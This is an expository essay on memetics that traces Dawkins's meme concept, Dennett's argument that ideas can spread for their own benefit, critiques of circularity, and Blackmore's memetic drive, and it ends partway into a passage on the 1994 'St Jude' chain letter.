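# Memetics and the claim that ideas pursue their own propagation

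## Dawkins's proposal: ideas as things that get copied (1976–1982)

Memetics is the attempt to explain culture by treating ideas, tunes, phrases and habits as things that people copy from one another and that evolve as a result, much as genes do. The British biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) proposed it in *The Selfish Gene*, a popular book about genes whose last chapter turns to culture. He called a unit of culture that people copy from one another a "meme", shortening the Greek-derived "mimeme" to rhyme with "cream" and sound a bit like "gene". People later began using the word in a narrower sense, for joke images shared online.

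Dawkins's distinctive claim was about why some ideas last and others vanish. He argued that an idea may become common because it has features that make people pass it on, whether or not those features benefit its hosts (the people who hold the idea and may pass it on) or their genes. This reasoning comes from evolutionary biology.

### Natural selection in general form

Natural selection is usually described in terms of animals and the dangers they face. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents in how prolific they are. While all three hold, the population will change over time.

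Lewontin pointed out how little this requires. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or because of culture. Scarcity is not needed either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

Natural selection can act even on molecules that aren't alive. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made copies, with occasional mistakes. When the mixture also contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while one mutant version took 2.0. Over an hour, if supplies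 held out, the ratio of mutant to original would grow about 40,000-fold. Without the chemical, the two versions doubled at the same rate. Although nothing in the test tube wanted anything, the mixture filled with molecules that looked well designed for their surroundings.

Lewontin also cautioned that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection acting on things other than individual organisms, but almost no direct evidence for such selection. His caution applies to much of what follows.

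### Why a book about genes ended with something else

In the 1960s biologists were arguing about what natural selection favours. V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding when their numbers are high, for the good of the population. Most of his colleagues doubted this, since an animal that bred anyway would leave more young. W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene could spread by causing its carrier to die for several relatives, because the relatives might carry copies of the same gene. In *Genes and Memes*, a 1982 review of Dawkins's second book, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith presents these two debates as the key to what Dawkins was trying to do.

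Dawkins's answer was to count copies of genes instead of animals. On this gene's-eye view, an adaptation such as the eye exists because it helped the genes behind it leave more copies. Dawkins called genes "replicators" and the bodies they help to build "vehicles", which are mortal and are not themselves copied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), much of this extends the work of Hamilton and of George C. Williams, whose 1966 book had already defined the gene without requiring it to be made of DNA.

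Dawkins bet that all life, anywhere in the universe, evolves "by the differential survival of replicating entities". On this view, DNA has no special status and is just the replicating entity that happens to prevail on Earth. He used human culture as a second example, since one close to home would make the point better than speculation about distant planets. In notes to the 1989 edition, he wrote that he had wanted "to cut the gene down to size" and was not sure that culture really has what Darwinian evolution needs.

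Dawkins also complained that his fellow Darwinians tended to explain a custom by finding some biological advantage in it. They explained tribal religion, for instance, as a way of holding together a group of hunters who depended on cooperation. He found such accounts plausible, but he did not think they came close to explaining why human cultures differ so much.

His best non-human case was the saddleback, a bird that P. F. Jenkins had studied on islands off New Zealand. The males on one island had about nine songs among them, and each male sang one or a few. By comparing fathers with sons, Jenkins found that young males learned their songs from neighbours rather than inheriting them genetically. Occasionally a bird made a mistake in imitating an old song and so created a new one. The new song stayed stable for years, and younger birds copied it accurately. The songs therefore varied and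 were passed on without genes. But a theory of selection also needs some songs to displace others because birds copy them more readily, and Dawkins gives no instance of this.

### What makes a good replicator: the case of a tune

Dawkins later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Selection can work on replicators only if differences between versions carry over into the copies and affect how many further copies are made. He named longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity as three qualities that successful replicators share. He used the tune "Auld Lang Syne" as an example of a meme.

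Longevity is how long a copy lasts. The copy of the tune in Dawkins's head would last only as long as he did, and the one printed in his student songbook not much longer. He thought this mattered little because he expected other copies to exist on paper and in people's brains for centuries, so the tune itself would endure. Writing helps ideas last much longer, which is how he explained the survival of Jewish religious law over thousands of years.

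Fecundity, the rate at which copies give rise to more copies, matters far more. Dawkins suggests measuring it by counting the people who whistle a popular tune in the street, the journal citations of a scientific idea, or the sales of a style of women's shoe. Something with high fecundity can still be short-lived, as most hit songs are.

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches what it was copied from. A version that spreads more easily gains nothing lasting if the next singer changes the feature that helped it spread. "Auld Lang Syne" turned out to be a better example than Dawkins had realised, because it contains a widespread copying error. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everybody sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In the 1989 notes Dawkins asks how the mistake took over. Suppose nineteen people are singing the correct words and one is singing the wrong ones, in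 a room with a child who knows neither. The hiss of the "s" and the crack of the "k" in "sake" cut through the noise, and the correct line has no such consonants. When the refrain comes round again, the child sings what was easiest to hear. The new words spread this way even though nobody prefers them or gains by them.

It is a neat explanation and a good example of the method, but it is untested, and there is another possible explanation. "For the sake of" is ordinary English, while "for auld lang syne" makes no sense to anyone who does not know Scots. Singers who half-remember the line might each supply the familiar phrase independently, so the same wording would keep appearing without anyone copying another person's mistake. Dawkins did propose an experiment in which a few people would start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see what happened. If the altered line spread from the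 places where they sang it and appeared nowhere else, that would favour copying. He reports no attempt to carry out the experiment.

Dawkins admitted he was "on shaky ground" about how faithfully ideas are copied in general. A scientist who hears an idea and passes it on usually changes it. Dawkins had done this himself with the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas, giving them a new emphasis and blending them with other people's. Genes, by contrast, are passed on whole or not at all.

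He had two replies. The first was that blending can be an illusion. Children of a black and a white parent usually have skin of an intermediate colour because many genes each have a small effect, but those genes remain separate. Perhaps ideas, too, consist of many small parts that people pass on intact. His second reply was to define the unit flexibly. Dawkins treated a gene as any stretch of chromosome that survives enough copying to serve as a unit of selection, and he defined memes just as flexibly. If a broadcaster uses one phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as its call sign, that phrase is a meme. The meme of Darwin's theory is whatever all the people who understand the theory have in common, and the differences between their versions are "by definition, not part of the meme".

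That last step makes accurate copying true by definition, because if the meme is only the part that everyone shares, it can never be badly copied. Also, two biologists can share the core of Darwin's theory without one having copied it from the other. They may each have worked it out from the same evidence, using different textbooks. Critics later based an objection on this point.

### What "selfish" means

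Dawkins's titles and metaphors have caused a good deal of trouble. Maynard Smith recalls hearing a distinguished biologist argue passionately that genes cannot be selfish because they are not aware of themselves. Maynard Smith could not respond to such passion. He supposed that Dawkins had used the word "selfish" because he thought nobody would take it literally.

Dawkins explains that saying genes are "trying" to increase their numbers is shorthand. It means that genes which behave in ways that increase their numbers tend to be the genes whose effects we see, and it doesn't imply that genes want anything. Likewise, a selfish meme is an idea with features that lead people to repeat it, which is why we keep encountering it. The idea may help the people who repeat it, harm them or have no effect on them.

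Selection also implies competition. Rival versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, but ideas have no such places. Dawkins proposes that memes compete for attention, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once and an idea that occupies it keeps others out. Memes also compete for airtime, newspaper columns and library shelves.

Most of Dawkins's examples come from religion. One is the threat of hell fire, which has caused great misery and been very effective in keeping people observant. Dawkins doubted that priests were clever enough to have invented it for that purpose. He thought it more likely that the idea persisted because of its own psychological force, and that it became linked with belief in God because each helped the other persist. This explanation remains a conjecture because he did not compare religions with and without a hell.

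Celibacy makes the logic clearer, because it could spread as a meme while preventing its carriers from passing on their genes. A gene that made its carriers celibate would disappear, except in special cases such as the social insects. But if marriage takes up a priest's time and attention and so weakens his influence on his flock, Dawkins argues, a celibate priest would win over more boys to the priesthood, and so to celibacy. The habit could then spread through successive generations of priests who have no children. Dawkins leaves open whether marriage does weaken a priest's influence.

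Some of Dawkins's colleagues thought this explanation begged the question. If the idea of God spreads because it appeals to people, they argued, its appeal must itself be explained by how genes and natural selection have shaped the brain. Dawkins agreed that there are genetic reasons for having such brains, but denied that this settled the question. He argued that once brains can imitate, they make a new kind of copying possible, which need not keep serving the genes that gave rise to it. This seems logically sound. It establishes that ideas could spread without benefiting anyone, but not how often they do.

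Dawkins names the anthropologist F. T. Cloak as someone exploring the same direction. Cloak had put the idea more starkly in 1975, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Symbiology adoption sluggish* (2012). He wrote that our cultural instructions do not work for us; "we work for them". At best, he thought, we live in symbiosis with them, and at worst we are their slaves. Dawkins ended his chapter more hopefully. He argued that people, unlike genes and memes, have foresight, so they can foresee the effects of a selfish replicator and resist it.

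### Where is the meme?

Dawkins's 1976 examples of memes included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes, and ways of making pots or building arches. Some of these are in people's heads, some are things people do, and some are physical objects. Yet in the same chapter Dawkins quotes with approval his colleague Nicholas Humphrey's remark that a meme such as belief in life after death exists physically, as a structure in the nervous systems of millions of people.

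In *The Extended Phenotype*, his second book, Dawkins agreed with Humphrey and defined a meme as a unit of information "residing in the brain". Maynard Smith explains the change with a limerick. Under the 1976 definition, the limerick itself would have been the meme, whereas under the new one the meme was the structure in the brain that represents the limerick. The spoken verses were the meme's outward effect, as a body is the outward effect of its genes. When one person recites the limerick and a corresponding structure forms in a listener's brain, the meme has replicated.

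This made the analogy with genes neater but also exposed a difference. A cell copies a gene directly, using the DNA as a template. One brain has no such access to another, so a meme can replicate only through its effects, which the listener hears and has to turn back into a meme. Maynard Smith thought that this "may make a crucial difference", and noted that Dawkins acknowledged this.

The anthropologist Robert Aunger shows why in *What's the matter with memes?*, written some thirty years after the original chapter. Suppose one machine reads a stretch of DNA and prints its sequence as letters on paper, and another uses the printout to build the same DNA again. Information has passed through every step, but the paper is not a gene, since it cannot make a protein in any environment. The second gene exists only because an elaborate machine rebuilt it from a description. Aunger thinks that a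 book is related to a reader's ideas as the printout is to the second gene, and that the same is true of speech, so everything depends on whether the rebuilding yields a true copy.

Some accounts allow memes to exist outside brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats every instance of a message as equally a meme, whether it is in a book, on a tape or in a head, provided the message stays sufficiently unchanged. The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. If a meme is a string of words, a scribe or a printing press can copy it, and anyone can measure the fidelity by comparing texts. A perfect recital is weaker evidence of copying if the meme is a brain state, because two people may recite the same limerick while understanding it differently, and no one in 1982 could have compared their brain states.

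Dawkins had become more cautious by then. Aunger quotes him as suggesting that the meme idea's main value may lie in "sharpening our perspective of genetic natural selection" more than in explaining human culture. He had good reason to be cautious. According to *The Selfish Meme*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book on the subject, biologists already knew a lot about how genes are transmitted and mutate when Dawkins presented the gene's-eye view. He had very little comparable knowledge to build on about how culture is transmitted.

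### Counting new hosts

A simple calculation illustrates the claim that an idea can spread without being useful. Epidemiologists describe an infection by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case produces. For an idea, R is the average number of new hosts each host produces. (This is similar to biological fitness, which Maynard Smith defines, crudely, as an expected number of offspring.) In the simplest case, where each host spreads the idea in only one round, R is the number of people a host tells multiplied by the probability that each of them adopts it. Starting from N hosts, the number of new hosts in round *t* is N × R^*t*. The idea spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

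The first of two invented examples is a useful tip, such as a way to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Each person who adopts it tells 2 others, and each of those adopts it with probability 0.4, so the reproduction number is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If 1,000 people use the tip at first, they bring in 800 new users, who bring in 640 more, and the tenth round brings in only about 107.

The other is a chain letter that promises bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Each person who falls for it sends it to 10 people, each of whom falls for it with probability 0.12, which gives a reproduction number of 10 × 0.12 = 1.2. Starting from the same 1,000 hosts, the letter gains 1,200 new hosts in the first round, 1,440 in the second, and about 6,190 in the tenth, which is about six times the starting number.

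The calculation doesn't include usefulness, which can affect the result only through the two numbers it does include. The tip's usefulness presumably helps explain why people are more than three times as likely to adopt it as the letter. The tip still spreads less, because people who know how to remove candle wax seldom feel an urge to tell ten friends, whereas the letter includes a request to do so. In practice the letter would also eventually run out of new recipients, which the calculation leaves out.

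The calculation also ignores copying mistakes. Suppose that only 80 per cent of the people who send the letter on leave its wording intact. Each host of the original wording then produces 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 new hosts of that wording, and the original dies out. It would survive only if more than about 83 per cent left it intact. Altered chain letters might still spread, but if the changes were large and random, selection would have no particular version to improve. Williams had included a similar condition in his definition of a gene, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that its advantage must be several or many times the rate at which it changes on its own. Under Lewontin's conditions, selection can work with imperfect copies, as long as they resemble their source more than they resemble the rest of the population. So the question for memes is whether people copy ideas accurately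 enough for selection to shape them, and in 1982 nobody had measured this.

The phrase "for its own sake" raises another doubt. Everyone who forwards the chain letter has a reason, most likely a fear of bad luck, and that fear might fully explain the letter's success without any appeal to the letter's own advantage. A defender of Dawkins can answer that fear explains why a person forwards the letter, but not why the letter they received contained that threat. People also received letters without a threat, and threw them away. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later made much of this line of thought. But someone may have included the threat because they knew it would work, in which case a human wish explains its presence too.

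## Who benefits? Dennett's argument that ideas can spread for their own sake (1990–2001)

When a custom or belief lasts, people tend to ask who benefits, or *cui bono?*, as Dennett liked to put it. He argued that scholars overlook one possible answer, which is that the custom or belief itself benefits. He made this argument in a 1989 lecture to the American Society for Aesthetics that became *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* (1990), and developed it in *The Evolution of Culture* (2001), an essay for the philosophy journal *The Monist*.

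### The usual answer

The traditional account of culture, as Dennett describes it, treats languages, recipes, tools and songs as goods that people look after, trade, and drop when something better comes along. It always explains their spread by what some person wanted. On this account, Coca-Cola bottles turn up all over the world because more and more people prefer to buy a Coke. If advertising fooled the buyers, the explanation is that the advertisers, or whoever hired them, gained.

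Dennett thinks this account explains a great deal. A better fishhook spreads because it catches more fish, and no theory of memes is needed to explain that. But he doubts that every lasting custom must offer somebody an advantage, real or imagined. People may pass something on without noticing, without caring, or even while disliking it. In the 1989 lecture, he described catching himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a song he had never chosen to remember and thought no better than silence. The song's publishers presumably made money from it in the 1950s, but they gained nothing from his humming it thirty years later.

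Dennett made a similar point about beliefs. We usually think that people accept an idea because they judge it true, and we look for a further explanation only when a falsehood catches on or a truth does not. On Dawkins's view, we would instead take for granted that an idea spread because it was good at getting people to copy it. Dennett compared this change to one in physics. Aristotle's physics demanded an explanation for why a moving object keeps going in a straight line, whereas Newton took that for granted and explained only departures from it. The two views of ideas mostly agree about which ones spread, since humans would not have survived without some ability to choose ideas that help them. The newer view would therefore be useful only where the two disagree, as when people go on repeating something false, ugly or bad for them.

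### The ant and the fluke

An ant laboriously climbs a stalk of grass, though the climb does it no good. Its brain is infected with a lancet fluke, a parasitic worm that needs to get into the intestines of a sheep to reproduce. A grazing sheep is more likely to eat an ant at the top of a stalk, so a biologist trying to explain the climb has to ask how it benefits the fluke.

Dennett argues that a benefit explains nothing until someone shows how it leads to more copies of something. The ant's climbing leads to more flukes, so flukes that cause climbing become common. People copy ideas too, and features that make people copy an idea more often will become common whether or not they do those people any good. Even if such a feature benefits no host, seller or ruler, it still benefits the idea in the only sense in which anything benefits a fluke's genes, by leading to more copies.

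The genes matter here because the fluke that drives the ant does not itself benefit. A note in *The Evolution of Culture* describes this fluke as a kind of kamikaze pilot that dies in the ant's brain while its near-clones elsewhere in the ant's body go on to the sheep. In the same way, a tune "benefits" when more people hum it, even though the copy in each person's head dies with that person.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a fluke is an animal with its own body and genes that a biologist can find inside the ant, whereas an idea has no body apart from the brains, books and sounds that carry it. Dennett accepts that memes are less like worms than like viruses, which are little more than information in a protein coat. The ant example does show that an animal's behaviour can be well suited to a purpose that is not the animal's own, but the biology of ants cannot settle whether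 any idea has such an effect on people.

### Parasites, commensals and mutualists

Biologists sort the organisms that live in or on another species by their effect on the host. Parasites lower the host's fitness, commensals leave it unchanged, and mutualists raise it along with their own. Dennett expects to find memes of all three kinds, with vague boundaries between them, since no practical test could find the exact point where help turns into harm. In 1990 he counted writing, education and returnable bottles among the memes that do us good, and anti-Semitism and the hijacking of airliners among the pernicious ones.

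A meme's effect on its hosts may influence how it evolves. Dennett imagines a distant ancestor drumming on a log for no reason, and neighbours finding themselves drumming along. The habit could become established even if it wasted energy and scared away food. But if it did much damage, milder variants would tend to replace it, because they would leave more healthy people to pick them up. Dennett calls this a just-so story and offers no evidence that music began that way. Still, it implies a testable prediction that harmful habits should grow milder over time, other things being equal.

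It is harder to decide what harms people than what harms ants, because an ant's fitness is a matter of offspring. Recipes, farming practices and trade routes have multiplied by exploiting the human sweet tooth, and Dennett thinks they have probably lowered our genetic fitness. In terms of genetic fitness they look like parasites, yet people who eat cake are getting what they want. Wants also come from culture. Dennett imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to a cookbook, then to a cookery course, then to a protest about how badly the course is run, and eventually towards a law degree. People also judge such interests differently, and Dennett (1998) wrote in *Memes* that what one person considers scholarly connoisseurship can look to another like an addiction to trash.

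Here Dennett disagrees with Dawkins, who ended *The Selfish Gene* by saying that people can rebel against selfish replicators. Dennett calls the "we" who would rebel a myth, if it means a mind separate from its memes. The standards by which people judge a new idea are largely ideas they took in earlier. A tapeworm's host would have much the same interests without the tapeworm, but it is far less clear what a lifelong believer's interests would be without the belief. Anyone who calls a belief a parasite therefore has to say whose standard of harm they are using.

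### Reasons that nobody had

Talk of an idea's "benefit" makes it sound as if ideas want things. Dennett has two terms that help to avoid this. The first is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. We do this when we follow a chess game, or when we expect someone to stop at the supermarket on the way home from work. It also works for things that have no thoughts. *Comment on Boudry* (Dennett, 2018) gives the examples of a fish, an oak tree and the fluke. If we treat the fluke as if it wanted to reach a sheep's gut, we can predict that an infected ant will climb up the grass. The prediction succeeds even though the fluke is, in Dennett's word, "clueless".

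The second term is the *free-floating rationale*, a reason that explains why a feature exists although nobody ever had that reason in mind. The ant's climb has such a reason because it gets flukes into sheep, but neither the ant nor the fluke knows this. The sweet tooth also has one, since it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people who eat sugar are not trying to improve their genetic fitness.

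In these terms, "the chain letter pursues its own propagation" means that the threat led people to copy versions containing it more often than versions without it, and that this is why the letters now in circulation contain threats. Anyone who takes the intentional stance and asks what the letter would contain if it wanted people to copy it will predict a threat and a request to send it on. As with selfish genes, this does not mean that the letter wants anything or that it harms the people who forward it. An idea that pursues its own propagation in this sense can also be true.

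### Dawkins's "Viruses of the Mind"

*Viruses of the Mind* (Dawkins, 1991) makes the boldest case that harmful ideas can spread. Dawkins begins with a six-year-old who believes in Father Christmas, tooth fairies and Thomas the Tank Engine. He argues that a child has to absorb a language and the customs of her people very quickly, and that a mind built to take in so much useful information will have trouble keeping out harmful information. Dennett gives a similar reason why people tolerate parasitic memes. He argues that we are better off being able to learn from one another, even though this ability also lets in parasitic memes.

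According to Dawkins, a virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions it contains. Cells do both for DNA, as computers do for programs, and he thinks brains do both well enough. His evidence for accurate copying is regional accents, which are stable enough for a New Yorker to tell the Bronx from Brooklyn but still change over time. For obedience, he points to religious rituals and to the fact that most children follow their parents' religion. He guesses that brains copy about as faithfully as an RNA virus, but gives no measurement. Accents are also a favourable case, because a child hears the local vowels thousands of times but may hear a point of doctrine only now and then.

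Dawkins then lists seven symptoms of infection, in the style of a medical textbook. The patient has a deep conviction that is not based on evidence. He thinks that believing without evidence is a virtue and that mysteries are better left unsolved. He is hostile to rival faiths and to people who abandon his own, sometimes to the point of killing them. He usually shares his parents' convictions, and if not, he has probably met an unusually persuasive preacher. Finally, his feelings about his faith resemble being in love.

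Some of these symptoms would help a belief to last. People who regard doubt as a failing are less likely to examine their beliefs, including the belief that doubt is a failing. Dawkins expects ideas that help one another last in this way to spread together in "gangs", stable enough to deserve a name such as Roman Catholicism. But sharing one's parents' convictions is poor evidence of infection, because children also learn true things from adults, such as that the Earth is round.

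Several of Dawkins's examples have a more serious problem, because some person plainly gains. He describes television evangelists who collect money from the poor, and the cult leader Jim Jones, who had sex with his followers before leading more than 900 people to their deaths. Jones's teaching was a disaster for those who accepted it, but it served him very well for years, so *cui bono?* has the traditional answer that a person benefited. Dawkins also passes on Helena Cronin's suggestion that believers may be showing off by accepting doctrines that are hard to believe, like a peacock with its burdensome tail. If they win prestige that way, the idea's hosts gain too.

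Dawkins denies that science is a virus. He argues that useful programs spread because people try and recommend them, whereas a computer virus spreads only because it contains the instruction to spread. Scientific ideas have to pass tests of evidence, precision and repeatability, and he thinks faith passes none of them.

Critics complain that people find mind viruses only among beliefs they already dislike. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who defends the idea, concedes much of this in *Why mind viruses are real*, a 2024 Quillette essay. He observes that left and right both use the term and apply it to each other. In 2016 Americans accused one another of "Trump Derangement Syndrome" and "Clinton Derangement Syndrome". In *Darwin and Humanity*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore offers a criterion that does not depend on taste. She reserves "virus" for memes that survive despite being dangerous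 to the people who carry them or to those people's genes, such as pyramid selling schemes and quack medicines. Dawkins asks instead whether people checked an idea before passing it on, but he applies this test to science and religion as wholes, even though each contains both ideas that people have examined and ideas that they have merely repeated.

Dennett quotes Mozart on how ideas came to him unbidden, then admits in a footnote that the passage is a forgery. He had found it in a respected book on mathematical invention, used it in print in 1975, and decided to use it again because it suited his purposes so well. He offers this as proof that memes, once they exist, are independent of authors and critics. But by his own account, repeating the quotation benefited him, the meme's host.

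Dennett treats self-protecting ideas more even-handedly than Dawkins does. Faith discourages criticism that might undermine it. A conspiracy theory can explain why there is no evidence for it, since the conspirators are supposedly powerful enough to hide it. But Dennett also includes tolerance and free speech, because they too tend to disarm the forces that would suppress them. So a feature that protects an idea from attack doesn't show that the idea is false or harmful.

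### Is "the meme benefits" only another way of saying "it spread"?

The biologist Jerry Coyne objects that explaining an idea's spread by its ability to spread is like saying that aspirin relieves pain because of its pain-relieving properties. He made this objection in a 1999 review of Blackmore's book *The Meme Machine* and repeated it in *An evolutionary psychology book that shows the discipline's value* (2020), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. His later example was apple pie with ice cream, which the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams had argued prospers because it is good at proliferating, even though too much of it is bad for us. Coyne answered that the dish prospers because it tastes good, and that the interesting question is why it tastes better than the alternatives.

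Biologists can avoid the same circularity. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a moth that matches its background. We can know that it is fitter where birds hunt by sight without waiting to see whether its colouring becomes common, which might not happen if the right mutation never occurs. Wilson asks for a similarly independent measure of fitness in culture. Calling the opening of Beethoven's Fifth a powerful meme only because everybody knows it doesn't explain why it spread.

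Tyler (2011), in *Can memetics predict meme fitnesses?*, quotes Wilson and several other critics and replies that such knowledge already exists, since advertisers, editors and pop musicians make a living by predicting what will catch on. This deals with the circularity, but an advertiser's knowledge is about people, so the reply runs into a dilemma that Tyler quotes from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner. If memeticists explain an idea's success by people's properties and interests, they are giving the traditional explanation in new words. If they leave people out, they are back to saying that ideas survive because they are likely to survive.

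Dennett pointed to the way out in 1990, when he said that the theory becomes interesting at the exceptions. The invented chain letter has a reproduction number of 1.2. Suppose that without the threat, only 5 in 100 recipients would fall for it instead of 12. The number would then be 0.5, and the letter would die out. The threat's effect on the people involved has to be measured separately. If it entertains recipients or benefits them in some other way, their gain explains the letter's success. If it makes money for whoever started the letter, the traditional explanation also works. Saying that the letter benefits adds something new only if the threat raises the reproduction number without helping the hosts or the promoters, or while harming them.

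Fear of bad luck explains why the threat in a chain letter works, but only the letters' history can explain why they contain one. If threats appeared in a few letters by accident or as a joke, and those letters then displaced the rest, selection explains why the letters now contain threats, and nobody's intentions do. Even if an author added the threat on purpose, what that author gained may not explain why it is still there decades later.

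Apple pie fails this test because the people who eat it enjoy it. The billboard on a commercial strip also fails, and Dennett himself sets it aside in a footnote because it serves the seller's ulterior purpose of getting our money. The tune that he could not stop humming comes closer to passing. Conspiracy theories are a plausible case. Dennett predicts that they will persist quite independently of their truth, but he does not compare theories that have the built-in excuse with theories that lack it, or ask whether believers enjoy feeling that they know a secret.

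The philosopher Ruth Millikan doubted that there would be many real cases. She accepted that human learning sometimes misfires, but saw no reason why this should systematically produce memes with purposes different from those of our genes or our own minds. Dennett replied that the ant's climb is not just a misfire, because evolution designed the parasitic fluke to exploit the ant, and that a meme can evolve to exploit its host as mindlessly as a fluke or a virus does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such memes are impossible, but Millikan doubted that they actually occur in any number. On that question, the comparison assumes the disputed point that people copy ideas accurately enough for this kind of design to build up. Dennett thought that Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis had found a real case in the European witch-hunts, the subject of *Parasites of the mind* (2018).

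### Ideas that people design on purpose

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed Darwinian accounts of culture because people create much of it deliberately. He argued that the ingenuity, beauty and truth of cultural products come from the minds that invent and understand them.

Two anthropologists had written that the spread of "snowmobile memes" among the Cree in northern Canada, who took up snowmobiles, would require decisions and so could not be natural selection. Dennett argues that it involved decisions and was still natural selection, as with domesticated animals. Breeders deliberately gave dachshunds their short legs and Holstein cows their huge udders, but he argues that the animals still evolved by natural selection, in surroundings where the strongest pressure happened to come from human choices. Horses spread quickly among Native Americans and dwindled after the car arrived.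 People decided how many horses to keep, but the rise and fall was still a change in the horses' fitness.

On this view, arithmetic and writing are like farm animals, because people value them and take care to reproduce them. Other memes are like rats, which thrive among us despite our efforts to get rid of them, or like the viruses that make us sneeze. Skilled design doesn't guarantee success either. Bach bred new music from hymn tunes that had already lasted for generations, but when Leonard Bernstein sat down with a friend in the 1950s to write a hit song, he failed despite his academic honours. Dennett points out that even an expert designer has to submit the result to an audience, and that Bernstein didn't get his wish to hear a stranger whistle one of his tunes until *West Side Story*.

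The reply shows that human design and natural selection are compatible. But if selection covers everything from a contagious hum to a Bach cantata, we can no longer tell who gained from an idea by knowing that it evolved by selection. The dachshund's legs are there because breeders liked them, and arithmetic is everywhere because it is useful. These cases fit the meme's-eye view without supporting it over the traditional one. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, makes the related complaint that Dennett uses "meme" and "natural selection" so liberally that the theory's empirical content is sometimes hard to identify.

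Dennett presented the meme as the ultimate beneficiary to give scholars a neutral point of view from which to compare explanations, including the traditional ones. He never claimed this was a discovery. In *Memes* he called Dawkins's original sketch "hardly a theory at all", since it had no mathematical models and made no quantitative predictions. Twenty years later he agreed with Boudry that a separate science of memetics was not worth pursuing, and that the meme's point of view is often of little use in modern culture. E=mc², for instance, is widespread mainly because the physics is good. But Dennett maintained that this did not explain why people print Einstein's equation on T-shirts, and not Newton's or Maxwell's, when most of them have only the vaguest idea what it means. The equation may simply be easily copied onto T-shirts, though people may also wear them because they enjoy looking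 clever.

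## Memetics as a research programme, and why it closed (1994–2005)

Dennett found the meme's point of view useful whether or not it ever led to a science. In the 1990s a small, scattered group of researchers tried to build that science. The most ambitious used memes to explain religion, consciousness and the size of the human brain, but the best evidence came from people with more modest aims, who compared copies of chain letters and online messages.

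### Why human brains are so big

Susan Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* (1999) was the most ambitious book in memetics. In *The Power of the Meme Meme*, Blackmore lists questions she thought the theory could answer, such as why we can't stop thinking, why we talk so much and why our brains are so big.

Blackmore defined a meme as whatever people pass on by imitation, by which she meant learning to do something by seeing it done. This rules out many habits that spread. When one person's yawn sets off another's, the second person has not learned how to yawn. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, also discusses the blue tits that tore the foil tops off milk bottles in twentieth-century England to get at the cream. The habit spread from village to village, but the birds already knew how to peck and tear at bark, and a bird that came across a torn top could have discovered the cream for itself.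 If so, the habit was part of the birds' culture but was not a meme.

Blackmore's account of the brain starts with early humans who imitated useful skills, such as lighting fires or preparing food. Good imitators learned more skills and left more children, so genes for imitating well spread. Other biologists would not reject this part of the theory. But once people could imitate, they also copied things that were merely catchy or impressive. She argued that people who could copy whatever was popular still did better than those who couldn't, partly because others preferred them as mates. Genes for bigger brains that were better at imitating therefore kept spreading, even when what people copied did not help them survive. She called this process "memetic drive". On this view, the large brain was a burden that memes imposed on genes, and language began as a parasite and only later became a partner.

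If Blackmore is right, imitation should be difficult and require a lot of brain capacity, and people should copy more faithfully than is useful. She cites experiments in which someone opens a box to get a reward, mixing necessary actions with pointless ones. When the box was opaque, children and chimpanzees copied the actions fairly accurately. When it was transparent and they could see which actions did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped the pointless ones but the children kept copying them. In a similar study, children aged three to five readily copied pointless actions, while none of 46 bonobos did. Blackmore counted several of the theory's key predictions as confirmed in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, written five years after her book.

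A more ordinary explanation fits the experiments just as well. A child learning a skill often can't tell which steps matter, so copying all of them may be the best policy, even if a few movements are wasted. To favour memetic drive over this explanation, someone would have to show that brains kept growing in order to copy things that didn't help. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) criticises the theory for not specifying when this should happen, which leaves it unclear how anyone could test it. Songbirds are also hard for the theory to explain, since they imitate well with small brains, although a song is much narrower than what a child learns.

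Other scholars gave the book a mixed reception. Maynard Smith had thought it difficult to get testable predictions out of memes, but wrote in a review that Blackmore had gone some way to changing his mind. Many contributors to *Darwinizing Culture*, which came out of a Cambridge conference on memes, objected to her definition. In its conclusion, Aunger notes that psychologists, biologists and the philosopher David Hull all opposed limiting memes to imitation. He adds that psychologists did not agree on what imitation requires of a brain. This was a serious gap in Blackmore's theory, which explained the brain by the demands of imitation.

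### The family tree of a chain letter

In March 1994 a chain letter arrived in Vermont. Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) presented it in *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, a two-page letter to *Nature*, as a real specimen of what Dawkins had been describing. The Paper Chain Letter Archive preserves the text under its title, *With Love All Things are Possible* (1994). It tells the recipient to send out 20 copies within 96 hours and promises good luck within four days. In its stories, an office employee called Carl Dobbit forgot to send his copies and lost his job, then mailed them and got a better one. Dolan Fairchild threw the letter away and died nine days later. A young woman in California received a copy so faded that she could hardly read it, put off retyping it, and had expensive car trouble until she did.

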